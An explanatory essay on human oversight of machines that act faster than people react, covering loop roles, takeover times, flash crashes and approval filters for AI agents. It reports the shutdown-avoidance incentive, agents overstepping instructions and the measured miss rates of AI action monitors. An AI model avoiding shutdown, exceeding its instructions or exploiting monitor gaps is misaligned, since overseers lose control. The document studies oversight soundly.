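# Human oversight of machines that decide faster than people can react

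## What oversight means when the machine is faster than the person

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does, approving or correcting it, and stopping it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight, including the ability to override the system and reverse its output. People need time to do all of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output using AI. Developers wrote code faster but did not review it faster, and the company kept pace mostly by bypassing its human reviewers. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by another AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

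Code can wait for review, but a trading program or missile defense system often acts without waiting and can do harm before anyone notices a problem. Can people still control such machines, and do they control them better by judging individual actions or by deciding beforehand what the machine may do?

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine takes in data, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

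Whether a person can oversee a machine depends more on having time to intervene than on the design of the control room. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop if the machine needs ten minutes to do damage, but out of the loop if it needs only half a second.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the phrase "human in the loop" comes from several fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorize grave actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that uses tools and accounts to carry out many steps toward a goal. Anyone who uses one takes on all of these jobs, on top of the task they started it for.

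A person can be in the loop to different degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, which is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can branch at that point and the branches lead to more than one possible output. Merely being able to halt the program does not count.

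If a program asks the person no real queries, the person is a monitor who can only stop it. If it asks exactly one and returns the answer as its result, the person takes the last step, which corresponds to what theorists call a many-one reduction. If it asks more than one, with no limit fixed beforehand, the program and the person solve the problem together, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. An everyday route planner, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask when the driver has to arrive and who is coming along, and then perhaps recommend the train.

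Chiodo and colleagues favor joint work for safety because it gives the person the most chances to notice and correct faults. It is also the slowest arrangement, since every exchange has to wait for a person to react. As machines get faster, joint work is therefore the first kind of human involvement to be lost, and the stop button is the last. This is unfortunate because a stop button can prevent a bad decision but cannot improve one.

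In *oversight of actions*, a person reviews, or can veto, each thing the machine does, as when a bank customer confirms every transfer on a phone. In *oversight of policies and limits*, a person sets the rules, caps and stopping conditions, and the machine acts within them without review, as when the customer sets a daily ceiling of 500 euros on payments. The ceiling works at any speed, but it lets through a fraudulent payment of 499 euros.

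Many people choose to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users turn on full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which seems plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't include problems that users failed to notice.

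### What "too fast" can mean

The complaint that a machine is too fast runs together three problems, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a single action is over before anyone can react. After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in one afternoon, the data firm Nanex searched trading records and found much smaller events of the same kind in single stocks. It named them mini flash crashes and defined them as an unbroken rise or fall of at least 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, and a later rate of about a dozen a day in the US stock market. Many take milliseconds, so even more supervisors, or more alert ones, could not react in time to stop them.

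In other cases, people have time to review any one action but not all of them. At the company with the doubling order, code changes that AI had written waited longer for a human review than comparable changes by the same developers. The AI-written changes did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come from a backlog of reviews rather than from worse code. Software agents add to the backlog because they produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they permit. These users contribute little to oversight, even though they are formally in the loop.

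*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky an action is and whether anyone can undo it. A deployer could in principle hire more reviewers or slow the agent down instead, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight, even where it is possible, can undermine the reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

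Harm can also build up across actions that each look fine. One program sells, the price drops, and a second program sells because the price has dropped. A reviewer with plenty of time could have good reason to approve each order and still fail to prevent a crash. More time per action does not help here, so a person or a system has to monitor the combined effect of the actions. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies interactions among agents and subagents as a setting where oversight is hard to secure, and adds that familiar emergency tools such as kill switches (controls that stop a system outright) may not work on agents.

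People can easily misjudge which problem they have. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that in at least 60% of the events, the largest part of the price change came from a single market order, an instruction to buy or sell at once at whatever price is available. A cap on order size would be more relevant to those events than a rule against feedback between programs, which would mostly miss them. A popular explanation had blamed feedback within high-frequency trading, the automated trading that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second and holds positions briefly. Such interaction may still have been the main cause of the remaining events, up to 40% of the total. Prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40% of the events.

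### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief that a machine must remain under people's control, and open to their interference at any moment, because people made it. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May.

Wiener's argument holds even if machines are no cleverer than people, because over a limited range of tasks they act much faster and more precisely. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism can come too late to matter. To prevent a disaster, human understanding has to develop as fast as the machine's performance. Where it lags, people control the machine only in theory. Wiener compares this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts,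 but too late to avoid hitting it.

Wiener also argues that human action depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who cannot tell that it needs stopping. He compares such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand because they get no signal about the position of their limbs. When a machine takes in data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory happens in milliseconds, but it still runs too fast for the news that reaches its owner. Wiener says this trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

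Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is a case for oversight of policies, but it is demanding because people must get the purpose right in advance. Wiener's evidence was thin. Apart from programs that learned to beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, he argued from analogy and fable. He also gave little weight to a less demanding remedy, a second machine that is as fast as the first and exists only to halt it.

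Half a century later, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed control as one of four areas of work on robust AI in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. By control they mean whether people who built a system wrong can still fix it once it is running. For vehicles and weapons, they think it may be desirable to keep meaningful human control, with a person in the loop, on the loop or under some other protocol. They ask for research on how and when to pass control between an automated vehicle and its driver, and on how to direct human judgment to the decisions where it is most valuable. They also raise, but do not solve, a problem that is missing from Wiener's examples of the car and the factory. A capable system that chooses actions to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because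 it cannot complete the task once it is off.

### Meaningful human control

In the 2010s, diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons widely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control," but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first explain why having a person present is not enough. An operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on helps cause the result, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it meaningfully. Drawing on the philosophy of free will, they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

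*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well failed this test because it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fast machine with an excellent record may have the same defect, and its owners may find out only when conditions change.

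*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. That person need not be present at the critical moment. Modern aircraft, for example, have collision avoidance systems that swerve the plane out of danger, and pilots defer to them by default in split-second emergencies. The pilot cannot weigh the maneuver as it happens, but had an earlier duty to check the system or have others check it. Responsibility for a collision traces back to the pilot if they neglected that duty, or to the designers if the design was at fault.

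Together, the conditions describe control that changes outcomes and leaves someone answerable, not just a person's presence. They also allow people to exercise that control well before the machine acts, which critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro reject. Asaro holds that an operator has to decide on each attack close to the moment it begins. If he is right, no weapon that outpaces its operator can be under meaningful control, which largely settles the wider dispute over whether limits set in advance count as control. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, people can exercise control earlier, but someone involved at that earlier stage has to understand the machine. They doubt that military commanders currently do. On their account, a gap opens when programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine.

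The theory leaves open how reliably a system must track the relevant reasons, except that people should set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A system can also satisfy both conditions and still be used to do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

### Control beforehand, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that regulators and researchers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and they distinguish the two largely by timing. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only when combined with a control, because an alarm that flags an anomaly cannot prevent harm if nobody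 can act on it.

The distinction makes some very fast machines look unproblematic. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for anyone to supervise it as it works, but engineers control it by setting its limits beforehand. Hospital infusion pumps run within set dose ranges and flow rates, and airline autopilots within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. People also watch the pumps and autopilots, though Manheim and Homewood note that they still miss errors and suffer from alert fatigue.

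Limits suffice without a person only if designers formally describe the relevant systems and all the scenarios in which the limits must hold. That is possible for a fuel injection pump, but almost certainly not for a software agent with access to mail, files and money. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. People can list things like the accounts it may reach and the amount it may spend. These limits hold at any speed, but they will still allow some harm.

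Limits can also fail when they return the decision to a tired or hurried person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote rules in advance for an agent that would act for them through a simulated day, choosing *allow*, *ask* or *never*. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving actions one by one did. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, participants approved 133 themselves when an *ask* rule prompted them, and the other 15 ran automatically. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose *ask* and 10 chose *never*, although in this experiment *never* would have blocked every overreaching use of private data without blocking any action that the tasks required.

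## Measuring the time a person has to step in

Whether a person can stop a machine in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. After a fault, some sign of trouble has to appear, such as a warning light or an odd figure on a screen. The person has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act. Then the stop has to take effect, which can take a while if, for example, the machine has already sent off a batch of orders. The person prevents the harm only if these six times add up to less than the time from the fault to the harm:

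sign + notice + understand + decide + act + effect < time until harm

The first and last of these delays belong to the equipment. Subtracting them from the time until harm gives the *time budget*, the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which stepping in prevents the harm. The person's own four steps have to fit inside it:

notice + understand + decide + act < time budget

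An engineer can therefore enlarge the budget without making anyone quicker, by installing an earlier alarm or a faster stop.

The inequality suits harm that happens all at once, like a missile strike. Many machines do harm bit by bit, and then it matters how much they have done by the time they stop:

harm before the stop = rate of action × harm per action × delay

The delay here is the sum of all six steps. The formula assumes that the machine acts at a steady rate and that each action does equal harm, so it underestimates the total loss when early losses cause further ones. Before anything goes wrong, an owner who knows the delay and the largest loss they can bear can also use the formula to work out how fast the machine may run, or how much it may risk on each action.

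### Three worked cases

The figures in this table are illustrative, and all times are in seconds.

| | Trading program | Missile defense | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | 0.1 | 30 | 360 |
| Delay before the sign appears | 0.01 | 5 | 30 |
| Delay before the stop takes effect | 0.01 | 15 | 20 |
| Time budget | 0.08 | 10 | 310 |
| Time the person needs | at least 1 | 8 | 460 |
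| In time? | No | Yes | No |

A faulty trading program that sends 500 orders a second and loses $20 on each will lose $1,000, the most its owner can bear, in a tenth of a second. If a supervisor notices and reacts within one second, the program stops after 1.02 seconds, having lost $10,200. That is more than ten times the time available, and training will not close a gap of that size. An automatic check that halts the program after 5 milliseconds limits the loss to $50.

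A missile that closes at 1,500 meters a second and is first detected by radar at 60 kilometers arrives in 40 seconds. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor must meet it 15 kilometers out, to keep wreckage away from the defended site, the missile reaches that point after 30 seconds. The radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters a second needs 15 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew 10 seconds. A practiced crew that needs 8 seconds will just manage, but if the radar first detects the missile at 45 kilometers, the crew has no time left. Crews of the Patriot missile system also have only seconds to decide.

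A software agent meant to remove duplicates from a customer database instead deletes one live record a second. After six minutes it reaches records that have no backup. The unusual deletions appear in a log after 30 seconds, but the user is working in another window and does not look at the log for another five minutes. The user then takes two minutes to understand the log, 30 seconds to decide and 10 seconds to press stop, and the agent spends another 20 seconds finishing what it had queued. By then it has deleted 510 records, 150 of them permanently. A person could have stopped this agent in time if they had noticed the problem sooner. If an audible alarm had brought the user to the log in 10 seconds, the agent would have stopped after 220 deletions, all of them recoverable.

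The time until harm is usually the least well-known term. A missile's speed and distance determine it, but the owner of a software agent may learn only afterwards which records had no backup. Experiments can measure the terms that depend on people.

### Reacting and watching

Psychologists measure *simple reaction time* by having a person press a key as soon as a light or sound comes on, which usually takes a fifth to a quarter of a second. Tests of *choice reaction time* use several possible signals, each with its own key. People take longer to respond in these tests, and each doubling of the number of signals adds a roughly constant amount of time.

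Practical tasks take longer still. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The correct response was obvious, so this is close to the best we can expect from a driver. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need about one second to notice a cue and physically react to it.

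All these figures hold only if the person is paying attention. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force doubted that people could be relied on to do so, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the question. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps on a simulated radar display and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

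Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from research on attention that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If so, people cannot watch for rare faults, and an automatic alarm has to do it for them. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

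The 10% decline in Mackworth's tests is milder than Bainbridge's conclusion would suggest. But his participants had occasional signals to report in every session, while an operator may wait months for a real fault, so the laboratory figure could well be too optimistic. A missed sign uses up more of the time available to step in than a slow reaction does, because the delay lasts until another sign appears or somebody happens to look.

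### Taking over from a machine

A person who notices a fault may still not know what the machine was doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by giving people an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge, to help with a navigation task, varying how much the system decided, and then making it fail. People with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on around them, took longer to decide after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people process information passively when a machine does the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) then tested several intermediate divisions of labor, on the idea that people who keep part of the task will have less trouble taking back the rest.

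The best numbers come from automated driving. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in which people let a car drive itself, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, until an alarm or a visible hazard required them to take over. Takeover time ran from that moment until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

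Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and found that drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to an audible or vibrating alarm than to a purely visual one, though only a handful of studies tested this. Age made no consistent difference.

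Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. Some of them presumably used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Takeover times therefore partly depend on how rushed drivers think they are, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. A faster takeover is also not necessarily better, because in several of the studies drivers who had little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

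These averages are probably too optimistic for setting a time budget. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the averages exclude drivers who never reacted, even though they would have crashed. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a time budget should be. They define the budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. In their definition, takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The buffer gives the car time to get out of danger after that input. In the studies that recommended a budget, the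 average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, so takeover time made up less than a third of the total.

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over from an automated car. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation, and another that found 7 seconds too short for most drivers in real takeovers. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* suggests why. Across 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, for a total of 7.01 seconds. The slowest driver took 21.20 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

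Liang and colleagues report that when the time budget is very generous, drivers may mistake the early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. But individual drivers are hard to predict. *Highly automated driving* compared drivers' mental abilities with their collisions during takeovers and found that working memory mattered most for avoiding a crash. A car cannot easily measure working memory, although it can check whether its driver is holding a phone.

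Taking over is probably easier for drivers than for most people who supervise machines, because drivers can often see from the road why the car needs help. Someone supervising a chemical plant or a software agent has to use the control panel or log to work out what happened before the alarm.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge wrote about process industries such as chemicals and power, where computers ran the plant and operators mostly watched. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, including taking over when something went wrong. In Bainbridge's view, automation takes away the practice operators need to take over.

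Manual skill is the first thing operators lose when they stop controlling a plant by hand. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. That operator will have to take over when the plant is already misbehaving and needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal running.

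Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Even an operator with intact skills lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act without that preparation, on very little information. Understanding the process therefore takes several hundred times longer than the average driver's 2.72 seconds, and no alarm can shorten that time much.

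The machine can also shorten the time a person has to step in. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, which keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. By the time the readings change, the plant may already be close to failure. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to detect unusual movements in the process as well as out-of-range readings.

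Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. An operator watching an automated plant, a job Bainbridge described as "very boring but very responsible," can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. If a company wants people to follow the details, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

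The short paper *Ironies of Automation* argues mostly from industrial experience and other people's studies, and it does not measure how quickly skills decay. The driving experiments support part of the argument, since drivers took over a second faster after a single takeover. But they show only the effect of practice within one experiment and don't measure how much skill people lose over years without it. The argument also depends on people having once had the skill. If a company lets an AI review most of its code, reviewers who could still step in today may lose their expertise, and its newest developers may never build it.

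Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If a plant can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have drilled until they are automatic, which takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator. As an alternative, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults. For failures within a few seconds, she saw no role for the operator. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

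### Market events faster than any reaction

Mini flash crashes last less than 1.5 seconds, so they fall in that last category. On March 23, 2012, shares in the stock exchange operator BATS began trading at $15.25 and fell to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew them later that day.

Johnson and colleagues counted the 18,520 such events and also asked whether the fastest ones were different in kind. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of size made an event rarer by the same factor. As they included shorter events, the power law stopped fitting at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. Since a chess grandmaster needs 650 milliseconds to recognize checkmate, they inferred that people stop taking part at about this timescale and the market enters an all-machine phase.

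They explain the change with a model in which traders choose among strategies based on recent price moves. A strategy that looks back over *m* moves reads them as a string of ups and downs, and the model has 2^(m+1) different strategies for *N* traders to share. What matters is the ratio of strategies to traders:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

With 100 traders who look back over nine moves, there are 1,024 possible strategies, or about 10 per trader (η ≈ 10). Traders in this diverse state rarely pick the same strategy, and their orders largely offset each other. If they look back over only three moves, there are 16 strategies, η falls to 0.16, and many traders buy or sell together. Johnson and colleagues associate this crowded state with machines, because a very fast program has to be simple and cannot use much history. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, *N*, in the crowded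 state, but only in proportion to the square root of *N* in the diverse state. Quadrupling the number of traders would therefore quadruple the swings in the crowded state and double them in the diverse state.

The model explains why short events are so common. But Johnson and colleagues had price data that did not identify the traders, so they inferred the all-machine phase from the timing and sizes of the events. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit.

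Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules instead. The 5,140 events they examined, from four turbulent months in 2008 and 2010, lasted 413 milliseconds on average. US regulation protects the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $20. The next buyer on A offers $19, and the next on B offers $19.99 for thousands of shares. With an *intermarket sweep order*, a trader can take both $20 bids at once and sell the rest on A at $19, although B would have paid more. The price on A then collapses because of how the trader placed the order. The trades fit this pattern in 67.85% of the events.

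Golub and colleagues still suspect high-frequency traders, because ordinary investors cannot send such orders. They present this as speculation and, like Johnson and colleagues, did not know who had traded.

Braun and colleagues traced most events to a single large market order. They point out that a human trader could have placed such an order, whereas many small orders within milliseconds would require a program. Their data for 2007 and 2008 recorded times only to the nearest second, so they had to space trades evenly within each second, and they call for the same analysis with finer timing.

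Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, had data with finer timing. They found 526 events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014, and 1,461 in a slightly different set of 100 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on one day, January 28, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against a stock rushed to buy it back. American Airlines alone had 444 of that day's events. Without that day, 969 events remain, still more than in 2014, but two years and two sets of stocks are weak evidence of a trend.

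Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause of these events is thin liquidity, a shortage of standing offers near the current price. An order that arrives during such a shortage moves the price a long way, whoever sent it. The biggest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Most events fell just after the main session opened or after it closed, when traders cancel many of their standing offers.

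Braun and colleagues called an order large if it moved the quoted price a lot, which an order for few shares can do in a thin market. Their data also suggest that thin markets matter, since in 2008 Goldman Sachs stock had 124 events and Apple, with far more offers waiting at each price, had nine. Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although machines took over most of the trading during those years. This is evidence against the idea that the mix of people and machines drives these events, but it isn't conclusive, because programs may already have dominated the fastest trading by 2007. Henrichs and colleagues also lacked the full record of standing offers and do not rule out other mechanisms.

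The dispute makes no difference to a supervisor watching prices, because the average event in the sample of Golub and colleagues lasted 413 milliseconds, less time than a chess grandmaster needs to recognize checkmate. The supervisor has even less time than that to react, since a price has to move some way before anyone could tell a crash from ordinary fluctuation. The screen may also be out of date. In 38% of the events, the best displayed offers went untouched, which Golub and colleagues take to mean that traders had canceled them faster than the public data feed could report. Approving each order in advance would not help much either, since a trader can send a sensible-looking order just as the offers behind the price disappear.

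Which limits people should set beforehand depends on what causes the price swings. If traders misuse sweep orders, regulators can punish the misuse or ban the order type, and Golub and colleagues suggest both. If programs crowd into the same strategies, banning one order type will achieve little. Johnson and colleagues would add traders with different strategies, which makes the swings smaller in their model. If thin liquidity is the cause, a cap on the number of shares per order would miss many of the damaging orders. A limit on how far the price may move would catch them, as would a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when the price crosses a set threshold.

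People do have time to deal with the aftermath. The gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges averaged 0.58% in the minute after an event, up from 0.24% before it. A minute is long enough for a person to withdraw orders or call the exchange.

The cause also determines who can answer for an event. Golub and colleagues note that a trader who sends a sweep order sets the worst price they will accept, and therefore knows the order may trade far from the market. It is fair to ask that trader to explain the result. If a hundred programs use the same strategy at once, each owner can show that their orders were reasonable, and responsibility shifts to whoever sets the market's rules.

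## Choosing which actions a person approves one by one

A person takes time to approve an action, so approval cannot work for anything that has to happen within a second. It can work for most of what software agents do, such as editing files, sending mail or paying bills, because these actions can usually wait a minute. But agents take far more actions than anyone can review, so somebody has to choose the few that need a person's approval.

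### Sorting by reversibility, harm and frequency

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that determine how far an owner should automate an action:

- how much harm it does if it is wrong
- whether people can undo it, and how quickly
- how much time there is to decide, compared with the time a competent person needs for a review
- whether some check independent of the AI model can verify the result
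- whether an attacker could shape the information behind it

The paper treats reversibility as the most important factor, because a mistake that people can undo does limited harm. If an action has to be decided on faster than a person can review it, the owner must either automate it without individual approval or not automate it.

Frequency matters too, because reviewers have limited time and stop reading requests that come constantly. The examples in this table are illustrative.

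| Action | Can people undo it? | Harm if wrong | How often | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved history | Yes, in seconds | Small | Constantly | Run and log |
| Email one customer | No | Small | Dozens a day | Cap the number, hold briefly |
| Change a live website | Usually | Large | A few a day | Release in stages |
| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | Large | A few a week | A person approves |
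| Delete a database and its backups | No | Very large | Almost never | Forbid |

The actions in the last row are not offered for approval because one careless click would do too much damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that administer servers, forbids deletions in the live system but allows them with approval in the development and staging systems, where engineers build and test changes. Other changes run automatically in development, trigger a notice in staging and need approval in the live system.

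AI companies already use short lists of this kind. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, always asks before using an outside tool in a way that the tool's maker has labeled destructive, so the rule depends on the maker applying the label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic filter with more than twenty default rules in four groups. They block the agent from destroying data or sending it outside; weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing its own permissions; relying on things it has no reason to trust; and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic wrote these rules for a program to apply, but they would also make a good first draft of a list of actions for a person to approve. A company might add payments to new recipients and messages to large groups.

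Sorting actions by command name is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes any code hidden inside. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. It warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

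The list of actions that a person approves one by one can be short because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, sometimes without information about what happened after the call.

### What one reviewer can handle

Suppose a system takes 300 actions a minute and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check three a minute, or 1% of the actions. Checking everything would take at least 100 reviewers working without breaks.

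A filter can pick out the actions that most need a person. But even a reviewer who keeps up on average will have a queue at times, because requests arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing model assumes random arrivals, random review times and one reviewer who takes requests in order. It gives this result, where the delay includes the review itself:

average delay = average review time / (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use)

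If the filter sends 0.5% of actions to the reviewer, the reviewer gets 1.5 a minute and is busy half the time, so the average delay is 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 seconds. At 0.9%, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average delay is 200 seconds. At 1%, the queue grows without limit because the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a burst of requests.

In this model, one in twenty requests takes more than about three times the average, or two minutes at 0.5% and ten minutes at 0.9%. In the second case, hiring another reviewer would reduce the average delay from 200 seconds to 25. But the existing reviewer, working alone, could reduce it to 18 seconds by spending 10 seconds on each request instead of 20. A company that measures only delay would therefore prefer hastier reviews to a second reviewer.

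If agents stop and wait for an answer, the queue cannot grow forever, but the agents slow down to the reviewer's pace. Agents also tend to work in bursts, which makes delays longer than the model predicts.

In this model, if the system sent a person only its irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of all actions, as in Anthropic's sample, one reviewer would be busy 80% of the time and the average delay would be 100 seconds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The other 720 needed to go outside it. At 300 actions a minute, they would produce almost 22 requests a minute, enough work for more than seven reviewers.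 OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead. It approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so at 300 actions a minute a person would see one request every 11 minutes.

The person then depends on the filter, because they never see a harmful action that it lets through. A stricter filter misses fewer harmful actions but gives the person more to review. Anthropic tested its filter on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of bad actions missed to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases. At 300 actions a minute,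 the quick check alone would produce about 25 false alarms a minute, too many for eight reviewers, while the two checks together would produce about one.

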